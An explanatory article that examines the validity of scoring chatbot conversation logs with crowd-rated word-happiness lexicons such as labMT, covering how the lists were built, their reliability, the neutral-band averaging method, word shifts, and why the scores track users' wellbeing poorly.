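# Can word-happiness lexicons track the wellbeing of chatbot users? The validity of scoring conversation logs with crowd-rated common words

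## What a word-based wellbeing monitor claims to measure

A word-based wellbeing monitor is a program that estimates how people are doing from the words they type. It uses an affect lexicon, a list of words with a number for each word's emotional meaning. To build one common kind of lexicon, researchers take the most frequent words in a language and pay crowd workers to rate how happy each one feels. The best-known English example, labMT, covers about 10,000 words on a scale from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy). The program scores a text by averaging the ratings of the words that appear in the lexicon. Since about 2010, researchers have run such programs on Twitter posts, mostly to estimate the mood of cities, counties and countries.

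The proposal is to do the same with chatbots. An operator would score every message that users send and every reply that the model writes, average each set by day, and plot two lines. It would treat the user line as a measure of its users' emotional state and the model line as a measure of the model's emotional tone. If the user line fell in the week after a model update, someone would look into the update. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) does something fairly similar. It applied a lexicon-based sentiment analyser to user reviews of social chatbot apps and traced average ratings from one app version to the next. But people write reviews to give their opinion of a product, while they write to a chatbot mostly to get something done. That difference causes much of the trouble with using word scores to track users' wellbeing.

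### Who would want one

Companies already look for distress in their logs by other means. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Companies also want product feedback. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Google researchers had a language model grade the sentiment of developers' prompts, assuming that an annoyed prompt suggests the AI reply just before it was poor.

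Scale is the main attraction for researchers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, used roughly 36 million automated classifications of ChatGPT conversations. In *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures*, Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues (2023) write that stored text is inexpensive to analyse and available almost in real time. After an unexpected event such as a natural disaster, researchers can also use it to work out the earlier baseline.

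Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Government Accountability Office. Regulators have started to require some monitoring of users' distress. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and, from July 1, 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. In China, rules that took effect on July 15, 2026 require companion platforms to detect emotional distress, as Xinhua (2026) reported.

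All this monitoring reduces users' privacy. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that operators may have to analyse conversations and retain sensitive mental health information to comply with the Californian law. A word count looks attractive by comparison because it needs no human reader, costs almost nothing, and gives the same number for the same text in any year. OpenAI warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. A fixed word list avoids that problem, although the way people use language still changes.

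### Words, tone, feelings and lives

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. A word, a message, a mood or a whole year can have a valence, so it is easy to mistake the valence of one for that of another. Three more terms distinguish them.

Expressed tone is the emotion a reader would find in a message, whether or not its writer feels it. Felt affect is the emotion a person has at a given time, which researchers usually measure by asking. Wellbeing is broader and covers how a person's life is going for them. The OECD's (2025) guidelines for national statistics offices divide subjective wellbeing into affect, life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life, such as a life satisfaction rating) and eudaimonia, the sense that one's life has purpose and that one is living it well. A person's affect and life evaluation can differ. Someone with a newborn, for example, may be irritable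 for weeks and still rate life as a whole very highly. According to the OECD, affect questions are most accurate when they cover a short period, such as the past 24 hours, which is much too short to sum up a life.

The monitor can rank a user in despair above one who is content. Suppose a contented nurse asks which cancer drugs carry the highest risk of heart failure. Her message gets a low score because "cancer", "risk" and "failure" are unpleasant words, though a reader would see a neutral professional question. Another user, who has been in despair for weeks, gets a high score when he asks for a cheerful birthday poem for his sister, who loves sunshine and dogs.

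The two errors have different remedies. The nurse's word score doesn't match the tone of the nurse's writing, and any competent reader, human or machine, would correct the mismatch. A better reader would do little to correct the man's score, because he doesn't express his despair anywhere in the text.

For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations, excluded those in which people wanted content such as stories or blog posts, and ended with 131,484 in which people were seeking emotional or personal support. An automated tool that didn't use a word list graded the sentiment of users' messages and found that it typically rose slightly between the first three messages and the last three. Anthropic cautioned that the analysis captured "only expressed language in single conversations, not emotional states". It also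 noted that people may describe a problem at the start and then discuss it in more neutral language, which would raise the average even if no one felt better.

### How to check a reading

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given reading and use of a score, so a word list cannot be valid or invalid on its own. In *Reading Between the Lines*, for example, Google researchers used sentiment grades to judge the previous AI reply, so they left out the first prompt of every conversation, which has no reply before it. Using the same grades to measure developers' wellbeing would require quite different evidence, since a developer who swears at a failing test may be doing well overall.

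One requirement is reliability, meaning that a measurement gives consistent results. Cronbach's alpha is a common index of a questionnaire's reliability, and it approaches 1 when people's answers to the different questions rise and fall together. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, loneliness, belonging and similar topics, and reported good alphas in both waves, 0.88 in the first and 0.89 in the second.

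A daily word average can be very precise, because random error shrinks as the number of messages grows. Suppose the scores of single messages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average of a million independent messages then has a standard error of 0.5/√1,000,000, or 0.0005 points. At that volume, almost any change in the average will be statistically significant, whether or not users' feelings have changed.

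Checking a wellbeing score requires a criterion, which is an independent measure such as a survey answer. The score has convergent validity if it agrees with another measure of the same thing. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) compared scores from over a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to Gallup wellbeing surveys across US counties.

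Researchers usually summarize such a comparison with Pearson's correlation, r, which runs from −1 (one measure falls linearly as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together linearly). Jaidka and colleagues found r = −0.27 between labMT scores and life satisfaction, so counties whose tweets had happier words tended to have less satisfied residents. At least for comparing places, a monitor with that result would tend to give less satisfied ones higher wellbeing scores.

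In *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 adults spent two weeks telling a conversational agent about emotional events in their day, and rated their own valence from 1 to 9 in each of 1,093 sessions. Estimates from a word lexicon correlated with these ratings at r = 0.318, and estimates from a large language model with a plain prompt at r = 0.640. A straight-line prediction from the lexicon's estimates therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in self-ratings (the square of r), compared with 41% for the language model. If both measures follow a roughly normal distribution and two sessions are drawn at random, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher self-rating about 60% of the time for the lexicon and 72% for the language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

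These conditions favoured the lexicon, since everyone was describing an emotional event of their own. Ordinary requests for code or recipes should give it less to work with. (The lexicon was also a different one, NRC-VAD, so the figure is only a rough guide to labMT.)

Some criteria are yes-or-no, such as whether someone scores 10 or more on the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey of depressive symptoms. A score in that range marks at least moderate symptoms. For these criteria, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen person from the "yes" group a more depressed-looking score than a randomly chosen person from the "no" group. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With an AUROC of 0.60, the monitor would order 60 out of 100 such pairs correctly. AUROC doesn't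 depend on how rare the condition is, so it can make the monitor look much better than it would be in use.

### The five premises

To get from a list of rated words to a claim about the state of a user population, all of the following have to hold well enough for the use in question:

1. The crowd's ratings capture the valence of words.
2. The average of those ratings captures the tone of a text. (The nurse's question is a counterexample.)
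3. The tone of the text is what the user expresses. This fails when a user pastes in a landlord's furious email and asks for a summary, because the fury belongs to the landlord.
4. What users express tracks what they feel. The man who wants the birthday poem breaks this one.
5. Movement in the average over all logs tracks movement in the population's wellbeing. If students leave for the summer and office workers stay, the line can move although nobody feels any different.

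Evidence for one premise does little for the others. A careful study showing that raters agree about "cancer" supports the first and leaves the remaining four where they were. Moderate success at each step can also add up to rather little. Suppose a word score correlates at 0.6 with expressed tone, and expressed tone at 0.5 with felt affect. If the errors at the two steps are unrelated, the score correlates with felt affect at only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. (These are invented figures, though the result happens to land near what Quan and colleagues measured.)

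The fifth premise doesn't fit this simple multiplication, because averaging over millions of people cancels out personal quirks and can make a population average much more informative than any one person's score. But averaging doesn't remove influences that shift many people's words in the same direction at once, such as a regional habit, a new feature that attracts poets, or exam season. Such influences can even reverse a correlation. Jaidka and colleagues trace the negative correlations in the county data largely to cultural and socioeconomic differences in how people use a few very common words.

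The line for the model's replies is meant to measure only the tone of the text, so it depends on just the first two premises and requires no inference about what anyone feels. It does not measure whether more cheerful replies help users.

### Level, change and individuals

How much has to hold depends on what the operator wants to know. A simple model makes this concrete. Let S be the daily average score, W the wellbeing of users, and M the mix of people and tasks in the logs on that day:

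S = a + bW + cM + noise

An operator who wants the level of wellbeing ("our users are doing well") has to know a, b and c, and has to measure M. For change, the operator subtracts one day from another, and a drops out:

S₂ − S₁ = b(W₂ − W₁) + c(M₂ − M₁) + noise

If medical and technical vocabulary lowers every day's average by 0.2 points, comparisons between days are unaffected. Tracking the direction of change therefore requires weaker assumptions than measuring level. b must be positive and reasonably stable, and the mix must stay constant or the operator must adjust for it. This is the best argument for the monitor, but it also limits what the county result can prove, because that result concerns differences between places rather than changes over time.

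Measuring change requires fewer assumptions than measuring level, but on Twitter those assumptions have been hard to satisfy. Kjell and colleagues describe the early time series as unreliable, and wrote in 2023 that methods already gave robust comparisons between regions, while methods for stable estimates over time were only just maturing. The early series were unreliable partly because studies drew a new random sample of users in every period, so M kept changing.

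Screening individuals needs far more than either. Errors that cancel out in an average of a million people remain in one person's score, and screening is harder still when few people are at risk. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are at risk, using OpenAI's estimate for explicit suicidal indicators, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would find 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and flag 49,925 others, about 37 false alarms for every correct one. None of the word-list results cited above comes close to that assumed accuracy.

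The new rules mostly require providers to identify individual users in distress, which is harder than tracking a population's average mood. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Chinese measures require a provider to respond with calming content when a user shows extreme emotions, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact when it detects a threat to life. A provider cannot meet these duties with a daily average, even one that tracks the population well, because the average does not identify the user in danger.

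## How common words are chosen and rated

The premise that crowd ratings capture the valence of words is the easiest of the five to test, because researchers can ask a second crowd to rate the same words and compare the results. The two sets of ratings mostly agree. The harder problems are choosing which words to include and accounting for context, since raters see each word on its own while writers use it in sentences.

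### Four collections of text and 50 raters per word

The name labMT stands for "language assessment by Mechanical Turk", after Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Peter Dodds, Christopher Danforth and colleagues, mostly at the University of Vermont, published the list in 2011. They started from four large collections of text: 821 million tweets, 3.29 million books from Google's collection, 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and the lyrics of 295,000 songs (Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues, 2012, *Positivity of the English language*).

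The researchers took the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four text collections, without judging whether a word was emotional. The lists overlapped heavily, so merging them left 10,222 different words. Workers then saw each word in isolation and rated how happy it made them feel, from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. The researchers averaged about 50 ratings for each word (501,110 ratings in all).

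| Word | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| laughter | 8.50 | 0.93 |
| love | 8.42 | 1.11 |
| whiskey | 5.72 | 2.64 |
| capitalism | 5.16 | 2.45 |
| the | 4.98 | 0.91 |
| cancer | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| suicide | 1.30 | 0.84 |
| terrorist | 1.30 | 0.91 |

*Augmenting semantic lexicons using word embeddings and transfer learning* (Alshaabi, Van Oort and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard deviation of a word's ratings is 1.38 on average. With 50 raters, a typical word's average rating has a standard error of 1.38/√50, or about 0.2 points. This is small compared with the differences between words, whose average ratings range from 1.30 to 8.50.

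Raters can disagree about a word even when its average is precise, so a score near 5 doesn't show that the word is emotionally neutral. "The" and "capitalism" have almost the same average, but most raters put "the" close to 5, while ratings of "capitalism" varied widely. Ratings varied most for "fucking", which has an average of 4.64 and a standard deviation of 2.93. Kloumann and colleagues found that many of the most divisive words were profanities or related to alcohol, tobacco, religion, sex or fast food.

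Some words also have both a positive and a negative meaning. Harp, Brown and Neta identified 32 such words in *Spring Break or Heart Break?*, and found that raters disagreed about them and took relatively long to respond. The average rating for such a word may fit neither meaning.

### Other ways to make a list

Researchers built most other lists by choosing words for their emotional meaning or by relying on expert judgement. Bradley and Lang's ANEW (Affective Norms for English Words, 1999) contains ratings for 1,034 words that researchers picked for their meaning. For LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a text-analysis program, experts sort words into categories such as positive and negative emotion but don't rate them. *Reply to Garcia et al* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2015) reports that LIWC's 2007 edition had 4,487 words and word stems, of which 407 were positive and 500 negative.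 VADER, a tool for social media posts, combines a rated word list with rules for features such as negation.

The 2013 list by Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert is closer to labMT in size and method. It has 13,915 words, mostly from film subtitles, and most words received valence ratings from 18 to 30 people each. However, it consists mainly of dictionary forms, so it includes "sing" but not "sang" or "sung".

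The largest lexicon is the NRC Valence, Arousal and Dominance Lexicon, from Canada's National Research Council. Arousal is how activating a word is, and dominance is how much control or power it suggests. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) introduced the first version, which covers about 20,000 words. Raters saw a few words at a time and picked the most and the least positive (best–worst scaling) instead of rating each word on a scale. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes the second version, which has 55,001 entries, including 10,073 phrases. Raters scored the new entries on a scale from −3 to 3, with about eight ratings per term.

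### What frequency selection buys and what it costs

Choosing words by frequency keeps the researchers' own ideas about emotion out of the list. It also gives labMT most of the common words in any large body of English text, including their inflected and informal forms. An operator could therefore score at least one word in nearly every message, even a request to convert cups to grams.

But many of the words the operator would score have little to do with emotion. Dodds and colleagues list labMT's ratings for function words (grammatical words such as "me" and "not") and for other words that LIWC puts in the same category. "Million" gets 7.38, "rest" 7.18, "first" 6.82, "me" 6.58 and "sixteen" 6.39. At the low end, "not" gets 3.86, "down" 3.66, "zero" 3.44, "never" 3.34 and "negative" 2.42.

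These are plausible answers to the question the raters were asked. Someone who sees "rest" alone may well think of a nap. In a chat log, however, "rest" will often come from a phrase like "the rest of the file", and a user who reports that the server is "down" has used a low-rated word without necessarily being unhappy. Negations are especially awkward. *Gauging the happiness benefit of US urban parks through Twitter* compared tweets from parks with control tweets and found that "don't" and "not" were among the negative words that were rarer in parks. People in parks may have less to complain about. But a chatbot user who writes "do not change the header" is giving an instruction, so an influx of users with longer instructions could lower the daily average.

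Errors in very common words matter most, because an average counts a word every time it appears. In the county tweets that Jaidka and colleagues studied, a handful of words, including "lol", "love", "good", "you", "my" and "me", accounted for roughly 20% of the positive valence that labMT measured. If people use one of these words in a sense the raters didn't have in mind, accurate ratings for 10,000 other words will do little to correct the error.

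Words that reveal a lot about a person can be too rare to make labMT's list. "Tumors" got in only because it ranked 4,876th in Google Books, and "abused" only because it ranked 4,589th in song lyrics. A word outside the top 5,000 in all four collections has no score. Clinical terms such as "anhedonia", the loss of the ability to feel pleasure, are far rarer than that. labMT also has no phrases, so for "give up" it would score "give" and "up" separately.

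How much a missing word matters depends on how the scores are used. Suppose a distress word makes up one in every million words that users type, and would have a rating of 2 where the average is 5.5. Adding it to the list would move the average by (2 − 5.5)/1,000,000, or −0.0000035 points, so a daily average would be nearly the same with or without it. The omission is much more serious when the goal is to find a particular user in danger, because the missing word may be the clearest sign in the conversation.

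### Do the lists agree?

To check reliability, Mohammad randomly split each word's ratings into two halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across all words. Over 1,000 random splits, the average correlation for valence was 0.99. That is very high for about eight ratings per word, and the study's design helps explain it. He told raters to choose "the options that most English speakers will agree with", not to report their own feelings, and he discarded all answers from anyone who scored below 80% on check questions with predetermined answers. Both steps make sense for a dictionary of shared meanings, but they probably also remove some of the real disagreement that labMT's standard deviations preserve. The 0.99 therefore doesn't show that people react to words in nearly identical ways.

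Agreement between separately made lists is stronger evidence, because the raters, instructions and dates all differ. For the words that labMT shares with the Warriner list, the medians differ by only 0.07 points. Dodds and colleagues also fitted straight lines between pairs of lists and found slopes between 1.04 and 1.08, where a slope of 1 would mean that both lists spread words equally far apart. This supports the first premise well, at least for words in general.

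Individual words can differ a lot. Reagan and colleagues (2017) compared six lexicons and listed the words on which ANEW and the Warriner list disagree most:

| Word | ANEW | Warriner list |
|---|---|---|
| fame | 7.93 | 5.45 |
| god | 8.15 | 5.90 |
| teacher | 5.68 | 7.37 |
| heroin | 4.36 | 2.74 |
| hospital | 5.04 | 3.52 |
| patient | 5.29 | 6.71 |

They attribute some of these gaps to small samples and different kinds of raters. Chance could explain a fair amount of the differences. If both lists had 18 raters per word and a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between a word's two averages would have a standard error of 0.5. The largest gap from chance alone among the 1,030 words compared would then be around 1.6 points. The gaps for "hospital" and "heroin" are within or near that range, but those for "fame" and "god" are well outside it, so changing tastes or different raters probably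 account for part of those two.

Lists that only sort words into positive and negative do worse on this test, because a disagreement reverses a word's sign. Hu and Liu built a list of about 6,800 terms from customer reviews, according to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020). Reagan and colleagues found "envy" marked positive in that list, which also marks "funny" and "joke" as negative. LIWC counted "heroin" and "friendless" as positive, presumably because they begin with the stems of "hero" and "friend". labMT avoids this stem-matching error because it rates whole words.

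### Why 5 is not the neutral score for a text

Most common words are rated above 5. Kloumann and colleagues found that 72% of the top 5,000 words on Twitter were, compared with 79% in Google Books, 78% in the *New York Times* and 64% in song lyrics. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 24 collections of text in 10 languages, with about 100,000 words and five million ratings. The median word was above 5 in every collection. The idea behind this, which psychologists call the Pollyanna hypothesis, is that people use and learn positive words more readily than negative ones.

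Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer challenged the result in a comment published in 2015. They argued that the survey itself pushed ratings upwards, perhaps because it marked the scale with cartoon faces and people tend to read an unsmiling face as slightly negative. As evidence, they noted that function words, which should be neutral, tended to be rated positively. Dodds and colleagues replied that LIWC's function words include "greatest" and "worst", and that plain ones such as "the" (4.98) and "of" (4.94) were rated neutral. The second point is more convincing, because a survey that inflated all ratings should have inflated the rating for "the" as well.

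The two groups also disagreed about whether a word's happiness depends on its frequency. The Vermont group reported that it hardly does. They regressed happiness on frequency rank, with the most common word ranked first, and over the top 5,000 words the fitted line falls by only 0.15 points for Google Books but by 0.39 for Twitter. Garcia's group instead regressed happiness on the logarithm of frequency and found that happiness rose by 0.089 points for every tenfold increase in frequency.

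The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the words, so it is the same whether frequency is expressed as ranks or logarithms. In the reply's figures for Google Books, happiness and frequency have a Spearman correlation of 0.20 in the word set from Garcia's group and about 0.01 in the original one. The difference must therefore come from the words that each side included. The original set is the 5,000 most common words in Google Books. The other also includes rarer words that entered labMT from elsewhere, such as "lolz", "bieber" and "tweeps", so it isn't a fair sample of rare words in books. The Vermont group has the better case for its own 5,000 words, but they can't show how happiness and frequency are related among less common words.

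Even by the estimate from Garcia's group, a word a thousand times as common as another would be only about 0.27 points happier. For monitoring, it matters more that ordinary text scores above 5, whether the positivity comes from language or partly from the survey. The control tweets in the parks study averaged 5.86, after the researchers left out words near the middle of the scale. A day of messages averaging 5.6 would be above the midpoint but still less happy than those tweets. An operator who treats 5 as neutral would therefore report cheerful users nearly every day. The baseline should be the usual score for the same kind of text, which an operator has to measure from past logs.

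### Whose ratings, and from when

About 95% of the people who rated the new NRC entries lived in the United States, and their average age was 34. That would be a narrow panel for a chatbot with users worldwide. Mohammad's 2018 work on the first version found statistically significant differences between demographic groups in how they understood the valence of words. More raters of the same kind would reduce the standard error but not those differences. A different panel would be most likely to produce different averages for words that labMT's raters disagreed on, such as "marriage" and "churches".

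The lists also become outdated. The first English version of labMT dates from August 2011 and the second from March 2020, according to the word-list page of the Hedonometer, a website that has used labMT to track daily happiness on Twitter. The vocabulary is older still, because the newspaper articles and lyrics end in 2007 and the books in 2008. The 2011 list had no word for Covid-19, and the team later added ratings for pandemic terms. According to Mohammad's *Breaking Bad*, the second NRC version likewise added many words that had become more common since 2018.

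Changed meanings are harder to spot than missing words because the program still finds a score for the word. Someone rating "hallucination" in 2011 would have thought of illness or drugs, whereas a chatbot user may mean that the model gave a false answer. Dodds and colleagues recommended repeating the ratings periodically and trying them with different demographic groups. Updating the ratings weakens one advantage of a word list for operators, which is that the same text gets the same score in any year. If the ratings change partway through a series, scores can jump on the day of the switch. To keep the series comparable, the operator would have to keep the old logs and rescore them with the new list.

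### Other languages

For the 10-language study, native speakers rated common words in their own languages. The researchers then used Google Translate to find words that came back unchanged after translation into another language and back. The ratings of these words correlated at 0.73 to 0.89 between pairs of languages. So even for words that translate cleanly, one language's ratings account for roughly 53% to 79% of the variation in another's. On average, Spanish words were rated the happiest and Chinese words the least happy. Even if both lists were perfect, it would therefore be a mistake to compare the raw scores of Spanish-speaking and Chinese-speaking users.

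Many researchers use the cheaper method of translating an English list and keeping the English ratings. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) used a translated version of the NRC lexicon on posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. This puts both languages on the same scale, but it assumes that each pair of words feels the same to both sets of speakers. The Vermont group's example of how this fails is "lying", which English raters took to mean telling falsehoods but Google Translate turned into the Spanish "acostado", which means lying down. Even so, the group thought in 2014 that translated scores would be serviceable when averaged over many words. By 2021 Alshaabi and colleagues, including Dodds and Danforth, were cautioning against reusing English scores because most words have no one-to-one match in another language.

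### Letting a model fill the gaps

Alshaabi and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict word ratings so that they could add new words to labMT without paying a crowd to rate them. One breaks each word into fragments of three to five letters and uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. The other is a small language model that takes the word and its dictionary definition as input.

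On words held back from training, the fragment model's predictions missed the crowd's mean rating by an average of 0.57 points, and the definition model's by 0.45. The researchers compare these errors with the standard deviation of 1.38 among human raters and conclude that the models perform at human level. This is true of one randomly chosen worker, but labMT uses the average of 50. If ratings follow a roughly normal distribution, the average of n workers misses the true value by about 0.8 × 1.38/√n points. This equals 0.45 when n ≈ 6, so the definition model is about as accurate as a panel of six people. That makes it useful for filling gaps, but much less accurate than the original survey.

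Both models also pull predictions towards the middle, so sad words are rated too happy and happy words too sad. "Suicide" and "covid" are among the 50 words with the largest errors for both. The fragment model can use "virus" to rate "coronavirus", but "covid" contains no useful fragment. The definition model needs a definition, and the free online dictionary the researchers used had none for 1,518 of labMT's words. Most of these were names, abbreviations and slang such as "lmao", and new slang is one of the main reasons to extend a list.

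Newer embedding methods still depend on crowd ratings. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance to define directions in an embedding space, and measures where other psychological concepts fall along them. The method can place concepts that no one has rated, but it can't correct a bias that the original raters shared, because their ratings define the valence direction.

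## How word ratings become a score for a text

Crowds rate single words reliably, but an operator needs a score for a message or a day of messages. Word-list programs produce one by averaging the word ratings, which ignores grammar and word order. An average can be badly wrong for one sentence and still work well for several thousand words, so the second premise depends heavily on how much text goes into each score.

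### The average and the neutral band

Reagan, Danforth and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking sentiment analysis methods for large-scale texts*, write the score of a text T as

h(T) = Σ h(w) f(w) / Σ f(w)

Here h(w) is the crowd's average rating for the word w, and f(w) is the number of times w occurs in the text. Both sums run over the words in the lexicon. If p(w) is w's share of all the scored words in the text, the formula becomes h(T) = Σ h(w) p(w).

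Much of any English text consists of words like "the" (4.98), "of" (4.94) and "it" (5.02), which pull every score towards 5 and make texts look alike. The usual remedy is to leave out every word in a neutral band, within a distance Δh of 5. The common choice for labMT is Δh = 1, which drops words rated between 4 and 6.

Suppose one user writes "The pressure of it defeated me" and another writes "Number the rest of the book". The first message is plainly sad and the second is neutral. With labMT's ratings and no band, their scores are:

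- (4.98 + 3.66 + 4.94 + 5.02 + 2.74 + 6.58) / 6 = 4.65
- (5.30 + 4.98 + 7.18 + 4.94 + 4.98 + 7.24) / 6 = 5.77

With the band, only "pressure", "defeated" and "me" remain in the sad message, and only "rest" and "book" in the neutral one:

- (3.66 + 2.74 + 6.58) / 3 = 4.33
- (7.18 + 7.24) / 2 = 7.21

The program ranks the two messages correctly with and without the band. The band widens the gap between them from 1.12 to 2.88 points, but mostly by raising the score of a routine request to 7.21. That score would indicate a remarkably happy text, since ordinary tweets in the parks study averaged 5.86 with such a band.

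Negation causes a different error. In a posted copy of the word list, *labMIT-1.0.txt*, "happy" is rated 8.30, "not" 3.86 and "anxious" 3.42. "Not happy" therefore scores (3.86 + 8.30) / 2 = 6.08, which is above the average for ordinary tweets, while "not anxious" scores (3.86 + 3.42) / 2 = 3.64. The program ranks the unhappy writer far above the calm one because it treats "not" as a mildly unpleasant word instead of using it to reverse the meaning of the next word.

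Changing the width of the band can change these scores a lot:

| Ratings left out | "The pressure of it defeated me" | "Number the rest of the book" | "Not happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.65 | 5.77 | 6.08 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.33 | 7.21 | 6.08 |
| 3.5 to 6.5 | 4.66 | 7.21 | 8.30 |
| 3 to 7 | 2.74 | 7.21 | 8.30 |

A band of 3.5 to 6.5 removes "not", so "not happy" gets the same score as "happy". With a band of 3 to 7, "defeated" is the only word left to score in the sad message. Some messages have no words left at all, such as "Repair the number", which the program has to skip even with the standard band.

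The choice of band matters less for large texts. When Reagan and colleagues scored Twitter day by day with several bands, the resulting series correlated strongly, though the series from the narrowest band (Δh = 0.5) differed most from the others. On Google Books, changing the band changed labMT's scores substantially, but the series remained highly correlated. An operator can therefore compare days scored with the same band, but shouldn't compare those scores with scores from a study that used a different band.

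(A neutral band for words is different from a neutral category for texts. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) used lexicon programs that score a whole post from −1 to 1, and classed posts between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral.)

### Which words moved the score

Because the score is a plain average, a program can split the difference between two texts exactly into one contribution per word. Researchers call this breakdown a word shift. For a reference text T₁ and a comparison text T₂:

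h(T₂) − h(T₁) = Σ [h(w) − h(T₁)] × [p₂(w) − p₁(w)]

The first bracket is positive if the word is happier than the reference text as a whole. The second is positive if the word is more common in the comparison text than in the reference text. So a score can rise because happy words became more common or because sad words became rarer. The formula is exact because the word shares in each text add up to 1, so subtracting h(T₁) from every rating leaves the difference between the two texts' scores unchanged.

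With the neutral message as the reference and the standard band, the 2.88-point gap breaks down like this:

| Word | Rating minus 7.21 | Change in share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| defeated | −4.47 | +1/3 | −1.490 |
| pressure | −3.55 | +1/3 | −1.183 |
| me | −0.63 | +1/3 | −0.210 |
| book | +0.03 | −1/2 | −0.015 |
| rest | −0.03 | −1/2 | +0.015 |
| Total | | | −2.883 |

The misread words, "rest" and "book", hardly appear in this result, because the reference text contains no other words and its average is almost the same as their ratings. They stand out against a large reference text, such as that of an ordinary day with a score of 5.86, in which both words are rare. "Rest" then contributes (7.18 − 5.86) × 1/2 = 0.66 and "book" contributes 0.69. Together they account for the whole 1.35-point excess, so an analyst would see at once that it came from these two words.

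Word shifts have exposed some large errors in the scoring of real text, but they can also support a score. Reagan and colleagues scored the 24 sections of the *New York Times* with six lexicons. The Society section came out happiest with four of them, including labMT. Its labMT score was 6.42, compared with 5.91 for the whole paper, and the top words in its word shift were "graduated", "father" and "university", which suit a page of weddings and graduations.

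MPQA, a list of about 7,200 words and stems marked positive, negative or neutral, ranked the same section 18th. Its biggest contributor was the negative stem "mar*", which matched 1,211 different words, above all "married". Hu and Liu's list ranked the section 11th, partly because its entry for "miss", meaning a failure or loss, also matched the title "Miss". Removing "miss" and "vice" from that list moved the section to first place. Blocking five entries in MPQA raised it only to 15th.

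These repairs can bias the score towards what analysts expect if they remove only the errors that produced unwelcome results. Analysts are more likely to look for misleading words when a result surprises them, and nobody had an independent measure of how happy each newspaper section was to check the repaired scores against. A chatbot operator could limit this bias by using old logs to settle the list of excluded words before looking at a new trend.

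### How much of a text the lexicon scores

Coverage is the share of a text's words that a lexicon scores. Of the six lexicons, labMT had the highest coverage of film reviews. When Reagan and colleagues gradually removed words from labMT, it became worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Reducing its ratings to just −1 and 1 also made it worse at this, so the finer scale carries useful information.

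The performance measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that actually belong to that class) and recall (the share of texts in a class that are given its label): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.5 for a coin flip between two equally common classes. The reviews came from a set of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative ones, classified by star rating and averaging 650 words.

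| Lexicon | Tweets with a listed word | F1, those tweets | F1, all tweets | F1, single reviews | F1, single sentences from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| labMT | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Hu and Liu | 67% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| MPQA | 73% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| LIWC (2007) | 60% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Warriner list | 97% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ANEW | 64% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

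labMT comes first on all tweets because it contains at least one word from every tweet. On the tweets that Hu and Liu's list could score, that list did considerably better (0.83), though those tweets may also be easier, since each contains a word that someone had marked as clearly positive or negative. For a daily average, a message without a score is not much of a loss as long as the skipped messages resemble the others. Frequency selection therefore has a smaller advantage for monitoring than the "all tweets" column suggests.

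labMT's F1 on tweets rose from 0.69 to 0.78 when the researchers used a random tenth of the labelled tweets to choose the cutoff between positive and negative. This fits the earlier point that 5 is the wrong zero for a text. With single sentences, no choice of cutoff helped labMT. It stayed at 0.54, barely better than a coin.

### Why the method needs thousands of words

If words were independent draws, the standard error of a text's score would be s/√n, where n is the number of scored words and s is the standard deviation of their ratings. With s = 1.5, a message with three scored words has a standard error of 1.5/√3, or 0.87 points. That is more than five times the 0.17-point gap between labMT's scores for all the positive film reviews (5.99) and all the negative ones (5.82). For 10,000 scored words, the standard error is 1.5/√10,000, or 0.015 points, which is small enough to detect that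 gap easily.

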